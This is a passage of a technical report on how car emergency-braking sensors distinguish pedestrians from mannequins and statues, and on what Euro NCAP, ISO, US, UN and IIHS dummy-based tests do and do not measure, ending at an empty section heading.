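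The legs add further shifts because they move at different speeds from the torso. A walker's foot is on the ground for about 60% of each stride. It covers the whole stride in the remaining 40%, so it averages 2.5 times walking speed while in the air. For someone walking straight towards the radar, the planted foot gives a shift of zero, the torso 710 Hz and the swinging foot an average of about 1,800 Hz. This spread, which repeats with every step, is the micro-Doppler signature. At 80 degrees, the swinging foot averages only about 310 Hz, so the signature is much narrower.

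In a moving car, everything ahead seems to approach, so at 50 km/h a lamp post straight ahead has a Doppler shift of about 7,100 Hz. The radar system subtracts the effect of the car's own motion, which leaves the lamp post, the statue, the mannequin and the standing man with shifts of about zero.

The standing man's chest moves as he breathes, and in principle radar can measure that movement. Suppose his chest moves 5 millimetres in two seconds, which produces a frequency shift of about 1.3 Hz. To distinguish that from no shift at all, a radar has to record the echo for roughly 1/1.3 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h with a figure 20 metres ahead, less than 0.6 seconds remained for the decision to brake. The car's vibration would also produce much larger shifts than the man's chest.

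Early test dummies had rigid legs. When a carrier moved one along, its radar return showed the Doppler shift of a walking torso but lacked the spread of shifts that a walking person's legs produce. A braking system that used leg motion to confirm a pedestrian might have ignored the dummy but braked for a person.

European carmakers and their suppliers worked with test-equipment companies to give pedestrian dummies moving legs. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, said in its announcement *Auto industry develops articulated pedestrian dummy* (2016) that static dummies could not accurately replicate a moving pedestrian. The carmakers had an interest in a dummy that their systems could recognise, because Euro NCAP introduced its pedestrian braking test that year and they wanted to show how well their vehicles performed. But the physics supports the change, and the group published its specification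 so that anyone could build a similar dummy.

ISO allows both static and articulated dummies. If a dummy's legs move, its micro-Doppler spread "shall" be comparable to a real pedestrian's, a firmer requirement than the one on echo strength. The dummy must not move its legs without moving forward or lean unnaturally for its speed. Arm movement is optional because real pedestrians don't always swing their arms.

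### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera needs no light source because it records the infrared radiation that objects give off, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres. Skin and most fabrics radiate in proportion to the fourth power of their absolute temperature. A face at 33 °C gives off about 47% more radiation than a mannequin at air temperature on a 5 °C night, but only about 4% more on a 30 °C evening.

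Walking hardly changes how warm a person looks to a thermal camera, but clothes make much more difference. The outside of a thick winter coat can be close to air temperature, and a hood and gloves may leave only a small warm patch at the face.

A mannequin usually takes on the temperature of its surroundings. A thermal camera can't detect one behind a shop window, because ordinary glass blocks thermal infrared. A bronze statue is less predictable, because polished metal gives off little infrared and mostly reflects its surroundings, while weathered bronze gives off more and can stay warm for some time after a sunny day.

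ISO makes thermal requirements optional. It notes that the dummies in common use in 2018 had no human heat signature, so they looked more like mannequins than people to a thermal camera. A car that used heat to confirm a pedestrian could perform worse on the test track than on the road. Some makers now offer heated dummies. 4activeSystems' product sheet *4activePA*, for example, lists heating as an option for its adult and child dummies.

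| Figure | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking person | Human outline with moving legs | Human shape that moves and changes | Body echo with a spread of shifts from the legs | Warm skin, clearest in cold weather |
| Person standing still | Human outline, almost constant | Human shape, almost constant | Body echo, no leg spread | Warm skin, clearest in cold weather |
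| Shop mannequin | Human outline, blank face visible close up | Human shape, constant | Often a weaker echo, no leg spread | Temperature of its surroundings |
| Metal statue | Human outline in one colour | Human shape, sometimes with very bright or missing points | Echo varies strongly with angle, no leg spread | Reflects its surroundings or holds the sun's heat |
| ISO 19206-2 dummy | Skin-coloured parts, with shirt and trousers in different colours | Human shape with suitable infrared reflectivity | Echo comparable to a person's, with leg spread if articulated | Human heat signature optional |

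### When the signal is missing

Walking legs and warm skin are good evidence that a figure is a person, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

Suppose a car passes 100 people and one mannequin, and its radar detects leg motion in 50 of the people. The other 50 are standing still or moving at an angle that hides the signal. That leaves 50 people and one mannequin with no detected leg motion, so each of them is still 98% likely to be a person, compared with 99% before the radar measurement.

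Adding heat as a second signal does not reliably separate people from mannequins. If a thermal camera detects warm skin on 40 of the remaining 50 people, ten people and one mannequin still show neither signal, so a figure without leg motion or detectable warmth is 91% likely to be a person. A car that ignored all such figures would ignore ten people to avoid one needless reaction to a mannequin. These numbers are invented, and the probability would be lower on a street with a mannequin outside every shop.

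The positive signals can also be wrong. An articulated test dummy has walking legs by design, and a heated one has warm skin too.

### The build of EPTa and EPTc

Euro NCAP's adult and child targets are articulated versions of the two figures in ISO 19206-2. The adult represents a walking man of median size, and the child represents a running six- or seven-year-old. ISO does not give the dummies explicitly male or female features because it holds that a braking system should not rely on a pedestrian's sex, although the adult's dimensions come from men.

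The dimensions of these targets vary slightly by manufacturer. The table compares the 4activeSystems dummies with those in *Euro NCAP Pedestrian Targets* (2024), a data sheet from MESSRING, another supplier of test equipment.

| | Adult, MESSRING | Adult, 4activeSystems | Child, MESSRING | Child, 4activeSystems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,820 mm | 1,800 mm | 1,120 mm | 1,154 mm |
| Shoulder width | 525 mm | 500 mm | 280 mm | 298 mm |
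| Weight | 6.3 kg | Under 7 kg | 3.0 kg | Under 4 kg |
| Torso angle from horizontal | 85° | 85° | 78° | 78° |
| Rated crash speed | 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |

The adult dummy's torso leans forward by 5 degrees and the running child dummy's by 12. MESSRING's adult dummy has leg movements for 3, 5 and 8 km/h, which the company calls walking, jogging and running. The child dummy has only one, for 5 km/h. A motion sensor starts the legs when the carrier begins to move.

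The 4activeSystems dummies that Rossman and colleagues measured have motors that swing the legs from the hips and batteries inside the lower back. Tethers from the adult dummy's neck to magnetic couplings underneath keep it steady. Adjustable covers below the feet hide the gap between the shoes and the ground.

ISO's guideline is that if a car fails a test and hits the dummy at 60 km/h, the impact should cause no more than cosmetic damage to the car, and a test crew should be able to repair the dummy with hand tools. This is why the dummies are light. MESSRING also uses a magnetic coupling so that the crew can reassemble the dummy quickly.

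These demands conflict with the radar requirements. Soft, light materials such as foam generally reflect radar poorly, while the metal in motors and batteries can produce strong echoes in the wrong places. The maker has to give the whole figure a radar echo close to a person's without adding hard parts that would damage a car.

The carrier is often a flat, self-propelled platform. 4activeSystems (2023) describes one that is 20 to 35 millimetres high, reaches 30 km/h and can withstand a 40-tonne truck driving over it. The company claims the platform has "zero radar reflectivity". ISO requires radar-absorbing material or similar measures at the mounting, so that the carrier adds as little as possible to the dummy's echo.

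### Checking a dummy against people

ISO sets out a three-step radar check for dummies. A laboratory first measures human subjects, or reference targets with a known cross section. It then sets upper and lower limits around those results. Finally, it measures the dummy at different distances and angles and checks that the readings fall between the limits.

ISO's main text gives few details about the human subjects. It describes sample measurements of "different demographics", which ISO then compiled into categories. An example graph shows adults measured at 76 GHz, both clothed and nearly unclothed, with the average and range for each. The limits therefore allow for differences between people, and a dummy is acceptable anywhere within them, even if it does not match the average person or any particular person.

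Rossman and colleagues tested how consistently one adult and one child dummy performed in such a check. They mounted two car radars, from Continental and Bosch, on a robotic cart that drove towards each dummy at 3.9 km/h, from 40 metres away to 4 metres away. They measured each dummy from the front, the back and both sides. The dummies stood still, with their legs straight and the leg motors off.

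The researchers ran ten measurement sessions, taking the dummies apart between sessions, and then repeated the series with a second method. The first method kept the radar at a height of 0.5 metres and averaged five approaches. The second combined approaches at three heights, from 0.23 to 0.90 metres, to reduce the effect of radar waves that bounce off the road or other surfaces.

ISO 19206-2 gives its example limits only as graphs for one unnamed radar, so the researchers redrew the graphs and calculated how much of each measurement fell within the limits. The results varied widely when the adult dummy faced the radar. With the Bosch radar at a single height, 7% to 100% of the readings were within the limits, depending on the session. From one side, at least 99% were within the limits in every session with either radar.

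Combining readings from three heights made the adult dummy's results steadier. Every side-on reading was then within the limits, but in one session with the dummy facing the Bosch radar, only 35% were. The child dummy's readings varied from all directions, and in one side-on session only 57% were within the limits. This is more concerning than the adult dummy's frontal results, because a child who runs into the road is usually side-on to the car.

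The variation seems to come from the dummies, because the researchers also measured the metal corner reflectors in every session, and the corrections they calculated from them stayed fairly constant. Small changes in how the parts fitted together after reassembly could be one cause, because a difference of a millimetre can change how the echoes combine, but the study did not test this.

These percentages matter mainly for fairness between tests, because two laboratories could present a car with noticeably different echoes from the same model of dummy. They do not show how closely the dummies resemble people. The study measured no human subjects, whose echoes also vary a good deal, and the researchers did not have the separate limits that ISO's procedure calls for with each radar model. The steadier results from three heights may slightly overstate how consistent the echoes would be for a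 car, since its radar stays at one height.

For comparisons with real pedestrians, Rossman and colleagues refer readers to the results in ISO 19206-2. They could make a more direct comparison with their own equipment by moving the cart toward a volunteer, a dummy and a shop mannequin in turn, using the same spot and the same radar. Repeating this with the figures walking or moving on a carrier would also test leg motion, which the NHTSA study left out.

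### How Euro NCAP approves a dummy

Euro NCAP only allows approved equipment in its official tests. Under its supplier guidance (Euro NCAP, 2025), it approves a dummy and carrier together, so a dummy that works with one carrier needs further tests before a laboratory can use it with another. The supplier must document that each combination meets the relevant parts of ISO 19206.

The supplier also has to show that the equipment moves accurately, with at least nine examples for each tolerance, such as acceleration or sideways drift. An approved laboratory then tests the same car with the new dummy and with an already approved one, and repeats certain tests at least three times. The supplier must repeat the tests with a carmaker or a major parts supplier, which has to confirm that the equipment worked properly.

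The back-to-back test shows whether a car responds to the new dummy as it does to the old one, which is useful because a car's rating should not depend on which company made the dummy. But the test can't reveal a flaw that both dummies share. If neither has warm skin, for example, a car with a thermal camera may treat both the same way and respond differently to a person. Evidence that the dummy resembles people has to come from the ISO documentation, and Euro NCAP does not publish the data that suppliers submit.

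*Euro NCAP approves pedestrian target for ADAS testing* (Wood, 2024) reported that laboratories could use an adult dummy called Soft Pedestrian 360 in all of Euro NCAP's adult pedestrian tests. AB Dynamics, which sells the dummy, announced in *Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP* (2026) that the child version was approved in June 2026. Foam surrounds the child dummy's components so that no hard parts are exposed.

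Larkin (2026), in *Euro NCAP approves full suite of AB Dynamics ADAS targets*, reports that the developers adjusted the child dummy's reflectivity after measuring it on a track with their own radar and lidar equipment. Its legs reproduce the gait of a walking child, whereas ISO 19206-2 describes the child figure as running. Walking and running would produce different micro-Doppler signatures, so two approved child dummies may look slightly different to a radar even at the same speed.

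### People without a standard dummy

SAE International's *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023), known as J3116, is the American counterpart to ISO 19206-2 and covers a similarly narrow range of people. It specifies one adult and one child mannequin for cameras, lidar and radar between 76 and 78 GHz, and has no thermal requirements. SAE first issued it in 2017 and reaffirmed it in January 2023.

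In August 2025, ISO (2025) added targets representing two younger children in a supplement, ISO/TS 19206-9. One represents an infant of 9 to 12 months and is 729 millimetres tall when standing, and the other represents a two-year-old and is 847 millimetres tall. Both have movable hips, knees, shoulders and elbows. The infant must be able to stand, sit and crawl, and the toddler must be able to stand, sit and hold a walking pose. When crawling, the infant is 342 millimetres high, well below the bonnet of most cars.

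These targets are mainly for parking and other manoeuvres at up to 30 km/h, where cars often rely on ultrasonic sensors, which send out sound pulses and time the echo. ISO requires each target's echo to be between 50% and 150% of the echo from a standard pole, at distances of 1 to 3 metres. It recommends leaving the targets undressed when testing only ultrasonic sensors, because fabric can absorb or reflect sound unpredictably. If the car combines several types of sensor, ISO recommends a T-shirt and trousers.

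The radar values for the infant and toddler targets come from measurements of older children, scaled down as ISO recommends. Because infants and toddlers are so close in size, ISO assumes that they have the same radar cross section. The resulting limits therefore rest partly on a calculation, and an error in the scaling would affect every target built to them.

Even with this supplement, the ISO targets leave out most kinds of pedestrian. They include no teenage target and no separate adult targets for a small woman, a very large man or an older person with a stoop. The adult target either walks or is fixed in mid-step. ISO 19206-2 does not define a posture for an adult sitting on the kerb, bending down or lying in the road, although the infant target can sit and crawl.

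Test dummies have no dedicated posture even for an ordinary adult waiting to cross. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes a stationary pedestrian dummy, but only as a distraction near the path of the walking one. A laboratory can imitate someone waiting reasonably well by stopping the carrier and keeping the dummy's legs still, but this won't reproduce the small shifts of weight, turns of the head and glances at traffic that a real person makes.

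Clothing is similarly limited. Testers can learn little from a black T-shirt and jeans about how a system would respond to a long skirt, a sari, a reflective jacket or a large umbrella. Makers sell alternatives, and 4activeSystems offers other colours, moving arms and a moving head. In the 2026 rating, carmakers can also earn credit if their systems recognise pedestrians with a different appearance, but Euro NCAP relies on the carmakers' field data for this and does not run a verification test.

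ISO marked the 2018 standard, ISO 19206-2, for revision in October 2024 and is developing a new edition after abandoning an earlier plan for an amendment. The 2018 edition remains in force for now, and Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol still uses it to define both EPTa and EPTc.

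## What emergency-braking tests with dummies measure and leave out

With an approved dummy, a laboratory can test whether a car brakes in time when a human shape crosses its path. In Euro NCAP's frontal pedestrian tests, every run puts a dummy on a collision course with the car, so braking is always the right response. A car that also brakes for statues and shop mannequins can therefore earn the same score in these runs as one that ignores them.

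### One run, from start to score

Euro NCAP calls its simplest pedestrian test Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Adult. An adult dummy walks into the road at 5 km/h from the near side, where the kerb is closest to the car. The car drives straight ahead at a set speed, in this example 60 km/h. The laboratory times the run so that, without braking, a chosen point on the car's front would hit the dummy. Here that point is a quarter of the way across from the near side.

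The track must be dry and the daylight even. Technicians set any adjustable braking system to its middle setting, and robots control the car's steering and speed. A run is valid only if the car stays between 60 and 61 km/h until it reacts, the dummy stays within 0.2 km/h of its own planned speed, and both stay within 5 centimetres of their planned paths.

In Euro NCAP's layout for this run, the dummy starts 4 metres from the car's centreline and reaches walking speed within the first metre. It gets to the impact point a little over three seconds after setting off, so the car is roughly 55 metres away when the dummy starts moving.

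If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, it needs 17.4 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so the brakes must engage about 1.04 seconds before the predicted collision. The dummy walks 1.45 metres in that time. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the dummy is still a metre outside its path when braking has to begin. To avoid the collision, the car has to predict from the dummy's position and movement that it will enter the car's path.

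A small delay makes a large difference to the result. The speed at impact follows from the distance left when the brakes engage:

impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left

A delay of less than a tenth of a second leaves the car 16 metres in which to stop, rather than 17.4, so it hits the dummy at 4.7 metres per second, or 17 km/h.

The laboratory records the speed at which the front of the car reaches an imaginary box drawn around the dummy. That speed determines a colour, and the colour determines the credit for the run:

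| Impact speed in a 60 km/h run | Colour | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 1.00 |
| Above 0, up to 10 km/h | Yellow | 0.75 |
| Above 10, up to 20 km/h | Orange | 0.50 |
| Above 20, up to 30 km/h | Brown | 0.25 |
| Above 30 km/h | Red | 0 |

Euro NCAP publishes these limits for tests in which a car approaches a stationary car, but it applies the same scale to tests with crossing pedestrians. The car in the example would get an orange rating and half the credit.

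This run is one cell in a grid of six car speeds and five impact points, which the laboratory can use by day or by night. Euro NCAP divides the grid into a standard range and a harder extended range. Before testing starts, the carmaker predicts a colour for every cell, and the score comes from these predictions:

standard score = points available × sum of credits ÷ number of cells

The standard range of this scenario is worth 0.5 points by day. If it had 18 cells and the maker predicted 15 green, two yellow and one orange, the credits would add up to 17 and the score would be 17/18 of 0.5, or 0.47 points.

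The laboratory then checks three randomly chosen cells from the standard range and two from the extended range, with a tolerance of 2 km/h on the impact speed. If the car matches the prediction in two of the three standard runs, the maker keeps 67% of the score. If it matches in one, the maker keeps 33% when the predictions came from approved simulations and nothing when they were simply claims. A maker can pay for two more attempts at a failed run, but the car must pass both.

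Checking so few cells is reasonable, since the carmaker does not know which ones the laboratory will pick. But the checks can only confirm how well the car brakes for the dummy.

### The other pedestrian scenarios

The frontal tests are worth 60 points, 10 of which depend on the pedestrian dummies. The points below include those for the standard range, the extended range and the robustness layers, which add variations such as clutter or unusual clothing.

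| Scenario | Dummy and its speed | Car speed | Light | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks out from the near side | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and night | 1.25 |
| Adult runs out from the far side | Adult, 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and night | 1.25 |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars | Child, 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and night | 2.5 |
| Adult crosses the road that the car is turning into | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–25 km/h | Day | 2.5 |
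| Adult walks along the road ahead of the car | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–80 km/h | Day and night | 2.5 |

The turning runs are pass or fail, so a car that touches the dummy at any speed gets no credit for that run. When the adult dummy walks along the road, a car can also earn credit at the higher speeds for warning the driver at least 1.7 seconds before the predicted collision. Warning much earlier carries no penalty.

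The dummy moves in all of these scenarios, so a car that treated every motionless human figure as a statue could, in principle, still earn all the standard points.

It would do worse in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026), where a child dummy stands still with its leg motors off. In one test, the car reverses towards the dummy at 4 or 8 km/h. In another, the car creeps forwards and testers press the accelerator hard when the dummy is 1.5 to 2 metres ahead, to imitate a driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake. These two tests are worth 3.5 of the 20 low-speed points.

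A car could pass these tests without recognising a child, because a system that kept it from hitting any obstacle, whether a child, a bollard or a mannequin, would do equally well. At parking speeds that may be the best design, since stopping for a bollard is useful too.

### No other human shapes on the track

Euro NCAP requires a plain background for its standard runs. Laboratories must keep the test area clear of any other people or objects that could disturb the sensors, and the view ahead may not "contain any silhouettes similar in shape to the test target". A statue or spare dummy beside the track would break this rule.

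The rule keeping objects such as human-shaped signs away from the test track makes results comparable between laboratories. If one laboratory had such a sign near its track and another did not, the same car might brake at different moments and earn different ratings. But the rule also prevents any standard run from showing whether a car distinguishes a pedestrian from something that looks like one.

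The tests require a car to brake for a soft figure of a certain size that moves in a certain way, but they set no limit on what else it may brake for. A car that braked for any upright object moving at walking pace could therefore get full marks. A system that detected living people perfectly but ignored dummies would score nothing, because no living person crosses the track.

The dataset scores described earlier penalize a detector for false positives, but the braking runs do not. A maker that tuned a system only for these runs would set it to brake on as little evidence as possible, because earlier braking can only reduce the impact speed.

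Real carmakers have other reasons not to make their systems brake too readily, such as customer complaints about needless braking. Drivers would find it hard to avoid such braking, because Euro NCAP gives points only to systems that switch on at the start of every journey and that the driver can't turn off with one quick press of a button.

Euro NCAP also lets carmakers weaken or suppress the reaction in the extended range while the driver is watching the road, to avoid irritating attentive drivers. The car must monitor the driver well enough to qualify. This could reduce needless braking for mannequins, but it would reduce braking for people in the same positions just as much.

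Euro NCAP now counts the smoothness and controllability of lane-keeping interventions in normal driving toward its rating, according to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* by Palao, Schram and colleagues. It has no equivalent score for how pedestrian-braking systems behave when there is no emergency.

### Variations on the standard runs

Euro NCAP introduced robustness layers in 2026 because cars that performed well on an uncluttered test track did not always perform well in slightly different conditions. In early trials, Palao and colleagues found that some cars with high standard scores braked much less effectively after small changes, such as placing traffic cones beside the road or partly hiding the dummy behind an object. The standard range still accounts for about 80% of the frontal score, and the extended range and robustness layers account for roughly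 10% each.

Some of the layers change how the car or the dummy moves. The dummy may walk 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start a quarter closer to the impact point, or cross at an angle. A human driver may take over the steering and accelerator before the predicted collision, because people steer less steadily than robots. Laboratories check these variations on the track, with one randomly chosen layer per scenario. If a layer fails in two pedestrian scenarios, the maker loses that layer in all pedestrian scenarios.

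Other layers change what the sensors receive, including rain, low sun, darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and the pedestrian's appearance. Euro NCAP describes a change of appearance as the same kind of road user with a different colour, shape or accessories. The appearance layer could extend what counts as a pedestrian beyond a dummy in a shirt and trousers, but carmakers earn credit for it with field data alone.

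For this purpose, field data means evidence from real-world driving that the system can detect and classify objects, or perform in some specified way, under the conditions of the layer. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) lists several acceptable sources:

- drives that collect images for training the detector
- long-term studies with a few instrumented cars
- large test campaigns with professional drivers
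- data returned by customers' cars

A maker can add test-track results, and the template has spaces for distances driven, detection rates and false-positive rates. Euro NCAP doesn't expect every maker to fill in every field, and it accepts other kinds of evidence when the figures are commercially sensitive. It looks for a reasonable effort to validate the system, and does not require a minimum detection rate or compare makers' figures.

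The firmest requirement is that the maker supply at least three video clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, for each kind of road user and each claimed layer, showing how the system classified what it detected. The maker also declares that the car's strategy for avoiding collisions stays the same in these conditions. Three clips of correctly classified pedestrians in long coats would show that the system can recognise a pedestrian dressed that way, but not how often it fails to, because the maker chooses the clips.

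Field data can include living people, which is an important advantage over track tests. A laboratory could dress its dummy in a sari or a rain cape, but it would still be testing a dummy. Customers' cars pass thousands of people in clothes that no laboratory would think to test, and a detection rate from those encounters would be better evidence than a few more dummy runs. However, a maker can get the credit without disclosing such a rate.

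The credit is also tiny. Euro NCAP divides the robustness points for each scenario equally among the layers that apply to it:

credit for one layer = robustness points for the scenario ÷ number of applicable layers

For the adult who walks out from the near side, that is 0.125 ÷ 10, or 0.0125 points. Across all five pedestrian scenarios, the appearance layer is worth about 0.11 of the 60 frontal points. In the earlier example with 18 cells, one green cell was worth 0.028 points, so recognising unusually dressed pedestrians in every scenario earns about as much as avoiding the standard dummy in four cells. A maker who cared only about the rating would have little reason to spend money on recognising these pedestrians.

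Palao and colleagues ran more direct tests before the rules were final. They used four cars and an adult dummy that ran out from the far side, and tested a high-visibility jacket, a dark dress, two pedestrians together, a dummy whose legs had stopped moving and one that jogged on the spot. The dummy with stopped legs is especially relevant to mannequins because the whole figure moves while its legs stay still. A car that brakes for it does not depend on leg motion to recognise a pedestrian.

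The 2026 rules have no layer for gait. Palao and colleagues explain that Euro NCAP left out some of the variations because they were impractical, hard to repeat or not relevant enough, but do not give a reason for each one. They also say it is too early to tell whether changes in appearance or movement matter more. In their trials, changes in movement usually had the larger effect, though some cars were very sensitive to particular changes in the scene.

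### A second dummy beside the road

The clutter layer comes closest to putting an irrelevant human shape in front of the car. Euro NCAP specifies 13 layouts for crossing adults, with objects such as a litter bin, parked bicycles, bollards, or a traffic light on an island in the middle of the road. Two of these layouts use a second pedestrian dummy that stands still.

In the near-side version, the standing dummy is 2.5 metres from the car's centreline, or 1.6 metres from the side of a car 1.8 metres wide. It stands 1 to 1.5 metres short of the other dummy's path, so the car would reach it first. In the far-side version, the standing dummy is on the island, 2.35 metres from the centreline.

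The walking and standing dummies look alike and are close together. In a 60 km/h run, they are equally far from the car's centreline about 1.5 seconds before the predicted collision. Less than half a second later, when the car must start braking to avoid hitting the walking dummy, that dummy is only 0.6 metres closer to the centreline than the standing one. The car has to track both and predict that one is about to step in front of it. If it merges them into one object, it may get the position or speed wrong and brake late.

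For the walking dummy, Euro NCAP accepts any result except red, so a car tested at 60 km/h can hit it at up to 30 km/h and still be accepted. There is no criterion for the standing dummy. The car should obviously not hit it, but a car that simply drives straight ahead will miss it by more than a metre.

A car could therefore pass this test for the wrong reason. If it mistook the standing dummy for someone about to cross and braked hard, it would stop before reaching the walking dummy, and the laboratory would record green, the same result as for a car that had interpreted the scene correctly.

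A run without the walking dummy would tell these two cars apart. With only the standing dummy beside the road, braking hard would be a mistake that the laboratory could measure. Euro NCAP's bulletin contains no such run. Even that run would only test whether the car can recognise a pedestrian who is not in its way. The standing dummy represents a living person, so a car that classified it as a statue and ignored it would also pass.

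Laboratories may seldom use these layouts. Carmakers use field data to claim credit for the clutter layer, and a laboratory tests it only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks. The layout would then be chosen at random from the bulletin, and most layouts contain no second figure.

### The false-positive dossier

One paragraph of the frontal protocol covers needless braking. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more slows by more than 35 km/h, the maker must submit a dossier to show that the system has a low rate of false positives in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this with "True Negative" scenarios, in which the car has no reason to brake.

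If this requirement applied to pedestrian tests, nearly every car that performs well would need a dossier, because a car that stops for the dummy from 40 km/h has reduced its speed by 40 km/h, which is already over the limit.

But the paragraph probably covers only head-on tests between cars. It appears directly below the scoring chart for those tests, the only ones Euro NCAP scores by speed reduction. The score in the pedestrian crossing tests depends on the speed at impact.

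Earlier documents support this reading. ANCAP's *AEB Car-to-Car Systems* (2024), from the Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP, requires a dossier specifically for the head-on scenarios, covering the likelihood of false positives and how the maker reduces it. The paragraph is missing from the scoring criteria that Euro NCAP (2025) published in March 2025. The chart for head-on tests in those criteria stopped at a speed reduction of 40 km/h, while the July 2026 chart went up to 80 km/h. Euro NCAP seems to have added the safeguard when it began crediting much harder braking against oncoming cars.

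There is also a practical reason to single out head-on tests. On an ordinary two-lane road, oncoming cars routinely pass within a metre or two, and on a bend they can briefly seem to be heading straight for the driver. A system that often braked hard for them would be dangerous. A similar concern applies to pedestrians on a narrow pavement, but the protocol has no separate dossier rule for them.

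The paragraph is not explicitly limited to head-on tests, so Euro NCAP could apply it more widely. Even then, carmakers would not know what to aim for with human-shaped objects, because the protocol gives no figure for a "low" rate and does not describe the True Negative scenarios. These could involve a mannequin or something else, such as a parked lorry on a bend.

Euro NCAP's field-data template is a little more informative. It defines a false positive as braking for an object that does not exist, or for a real object outside the collision path. By this definition, braking for a mannequin on the pavement is an error, but braking for one in the middle of the lane is not, whether or not the car classified it as a person. That distinction is sensible for a braking system. However, the template combines all false positives into a single rate, so a maker could report that rate without having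 counted mannequins at all.

### What has changed since 2015

Euro NCAP published its first pedestrian braking protocol in 2015 and began rating cars with it the following year. The first tests used an adult walking from the near side, an adult running from the far side and a child emerging from behind parked cars, all in daylight. Euro NCAP added night tests and an adult walking along the road in 2018, then tests with turning and reversing cars in 2020. The 2026 rules brought the larger grids and the robustness layers. In March 2025, Euro NCAP still planned to give points only to systems that could detect pedestrians walking as slowly as 3 km/h and reduce speed for them. By July 2026 it had dropped that condition, although makers can still choose to claim that walking speed as one of the variations. The tests now cover more places, more speeds and worse light than they did a decade ago,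 but the car is still meant to brake for the dummy in every one.

### The American, UN and insurers' tests

The US braking rule, Standard No. 127, is a pass-or-fail legal minimum. As of late 2026 it is not yet binding, and carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. Its pedestrian tests use an adult and a child mannequin, both based on the same ISO standard as Euro NCAP's dummies. Both mannequins cross the road, and in other tests the adult walks along it or stands still in the lane. The car must avoid touching them at test speeds of up to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario.

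The test with a stationary adult dummy is the most relevant to human-shaped objects. From 2029, a car would fail a US federal test if it treated a motionless dummy in its lane as a statue and drove on, so the law will in effect require cars to brake for mannequins. Euro NCAP has no comparable test at road speeds.

The US rule also tests for needless braking. In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h over the steel plate mentioned earlier, which is safe to cross but can produce a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. In both, the braking system may not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration, about 2.5 metres per second squared. The second test checks whether the car can ignore objects beside its path, but NHTSA did not include a version with a mannequin at the roadside.

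UN Regulation 152, which the EU and many other countries apply to new cars, includes a pedestrian test in which a dummy crosses at 5 km/h as the car approaches at up to 60 km/h. It also requires makers to design systems that avoid braking when a driver would see no danger, and it describes situations for checking this, such as turns at junctions, roadworks and bends. In one situation on a bend, the regulation appears to allow a stationary pedestrian dummy just outside a guard rail, straight ahead of the car before the road curves.

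If so, this would be the clearest case in these programmes of a human-shaped object that a car should not brake for. But the dummy still represents a person, who is safe behind a rail. A car passes the test by calculating that its path bends away from the figure, which doesn't require it to detect whether the figure is alive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars on similar dummy scenarios. Its tests have included an adult crossing the road, a child emerging from behind parked cars, and a motionless adult standing partly in the car's path and facing away from it. The car approaches the motionless adult at 40 and 60 km/h. IIHS has also added runs in the dark. It gives credit for reducing speed and for warning the driver in time, so a car that classified the motionless adult as a statue and ignored it would lose credit. None of the pedestrian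 runs penalizes braking.

| Programme | Must the car brake for a motionless human shape? | Tests of needless braking | Human shape in those tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Only at parking speeds | Possible "True Negative" scenarios, probably for head-on tests | Not specified |
| US Standard No. 127 | Yes, an adult mannequin in the lane | Steel plate, and a gap between two parked cars | No |
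| UN Regulation 152 | Not in the crossing test | Turns, roadworks and bends | Apparently, a dummy behind a guard rail |
| IIHS | Yes, to earn full credit, for an adult dummy partly in the car's path | None for pedestrians | No |

None of the four specifies a test in which a car should drive past a human-shaped object because it is not a person. A fair test of this kind would be difficult to write because the laboratory would need an object that a good system could recognise as lifeless. The only human-shaped objects it normally owns are dummies, which manufacturers design to keep systems from telling them apart from people.

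## Whether results with dummies hold for people

Laboratories score pedestrian braking by how often a car stops for a dummy. The rate that matters on the road is how often the same car would stop for a person at the same speed, in the same light and along the same path. Laboratories can't measure that rate directly without driving cars at people.

Carmakers could improve a car's results with dummies without improving its results with people, because they can buy the dummy, film it from every angle and rehearse the published scenarios as often as they like. If this inflated every car's score equally, the ranking would still be correct, but if some makers tune their cars to the test more than others, a car with a higher score may be worse at stopping for people.

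### How a car could become tuned to the dummy

Training images are one possible cause of a gap between results with dummies and results with people. A carmaker that practises the tests collects thousands of pictures of the same dummy in the same clothes, all labelled "pedestrian". A detector trained on them becomes very good at finding that dummy but may get no better at finding people. Outsiders can rarely inspect a carmaker's training images, so they have to infer whether this has happened from how a car responds when the dummy looks different.

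A maker can also tune the car to the dummy without training on it, by choosing the detector's score threshold on the test track. As an invented example, suppose that when the car must brake, the dummy's scores average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.02. People's scores also average 0.80, but their standard deviation is 0.10 because their clothes, builds and postures differ. If the scores follow a bell curve and the engineers set the threshold at 0.75, the car misses the dummy in about 0.6% of runs but misses 31% of people. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would cut the missed people to about 2%, yet the test result would hardly change. A dummy can therefore give a misleading result even when its average score matches people's, because its scores vary less.

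Neither of these requires intent to cheat, but deliberately recognising test conditions would. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. A pedestrian test also has recognisable features, such as an empty road, a robot holding the steering perfectly steady and a lone figure gliding on a low platform. The Volkswagen case shows that a large maker could do this, but it is not evidence that any maker does it with pedestrian dummies. Testers could look for such cheating by repeating a standard run on a closed street with a human driver and checking whether the car brakes less well.

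### The same dummy in different clothes

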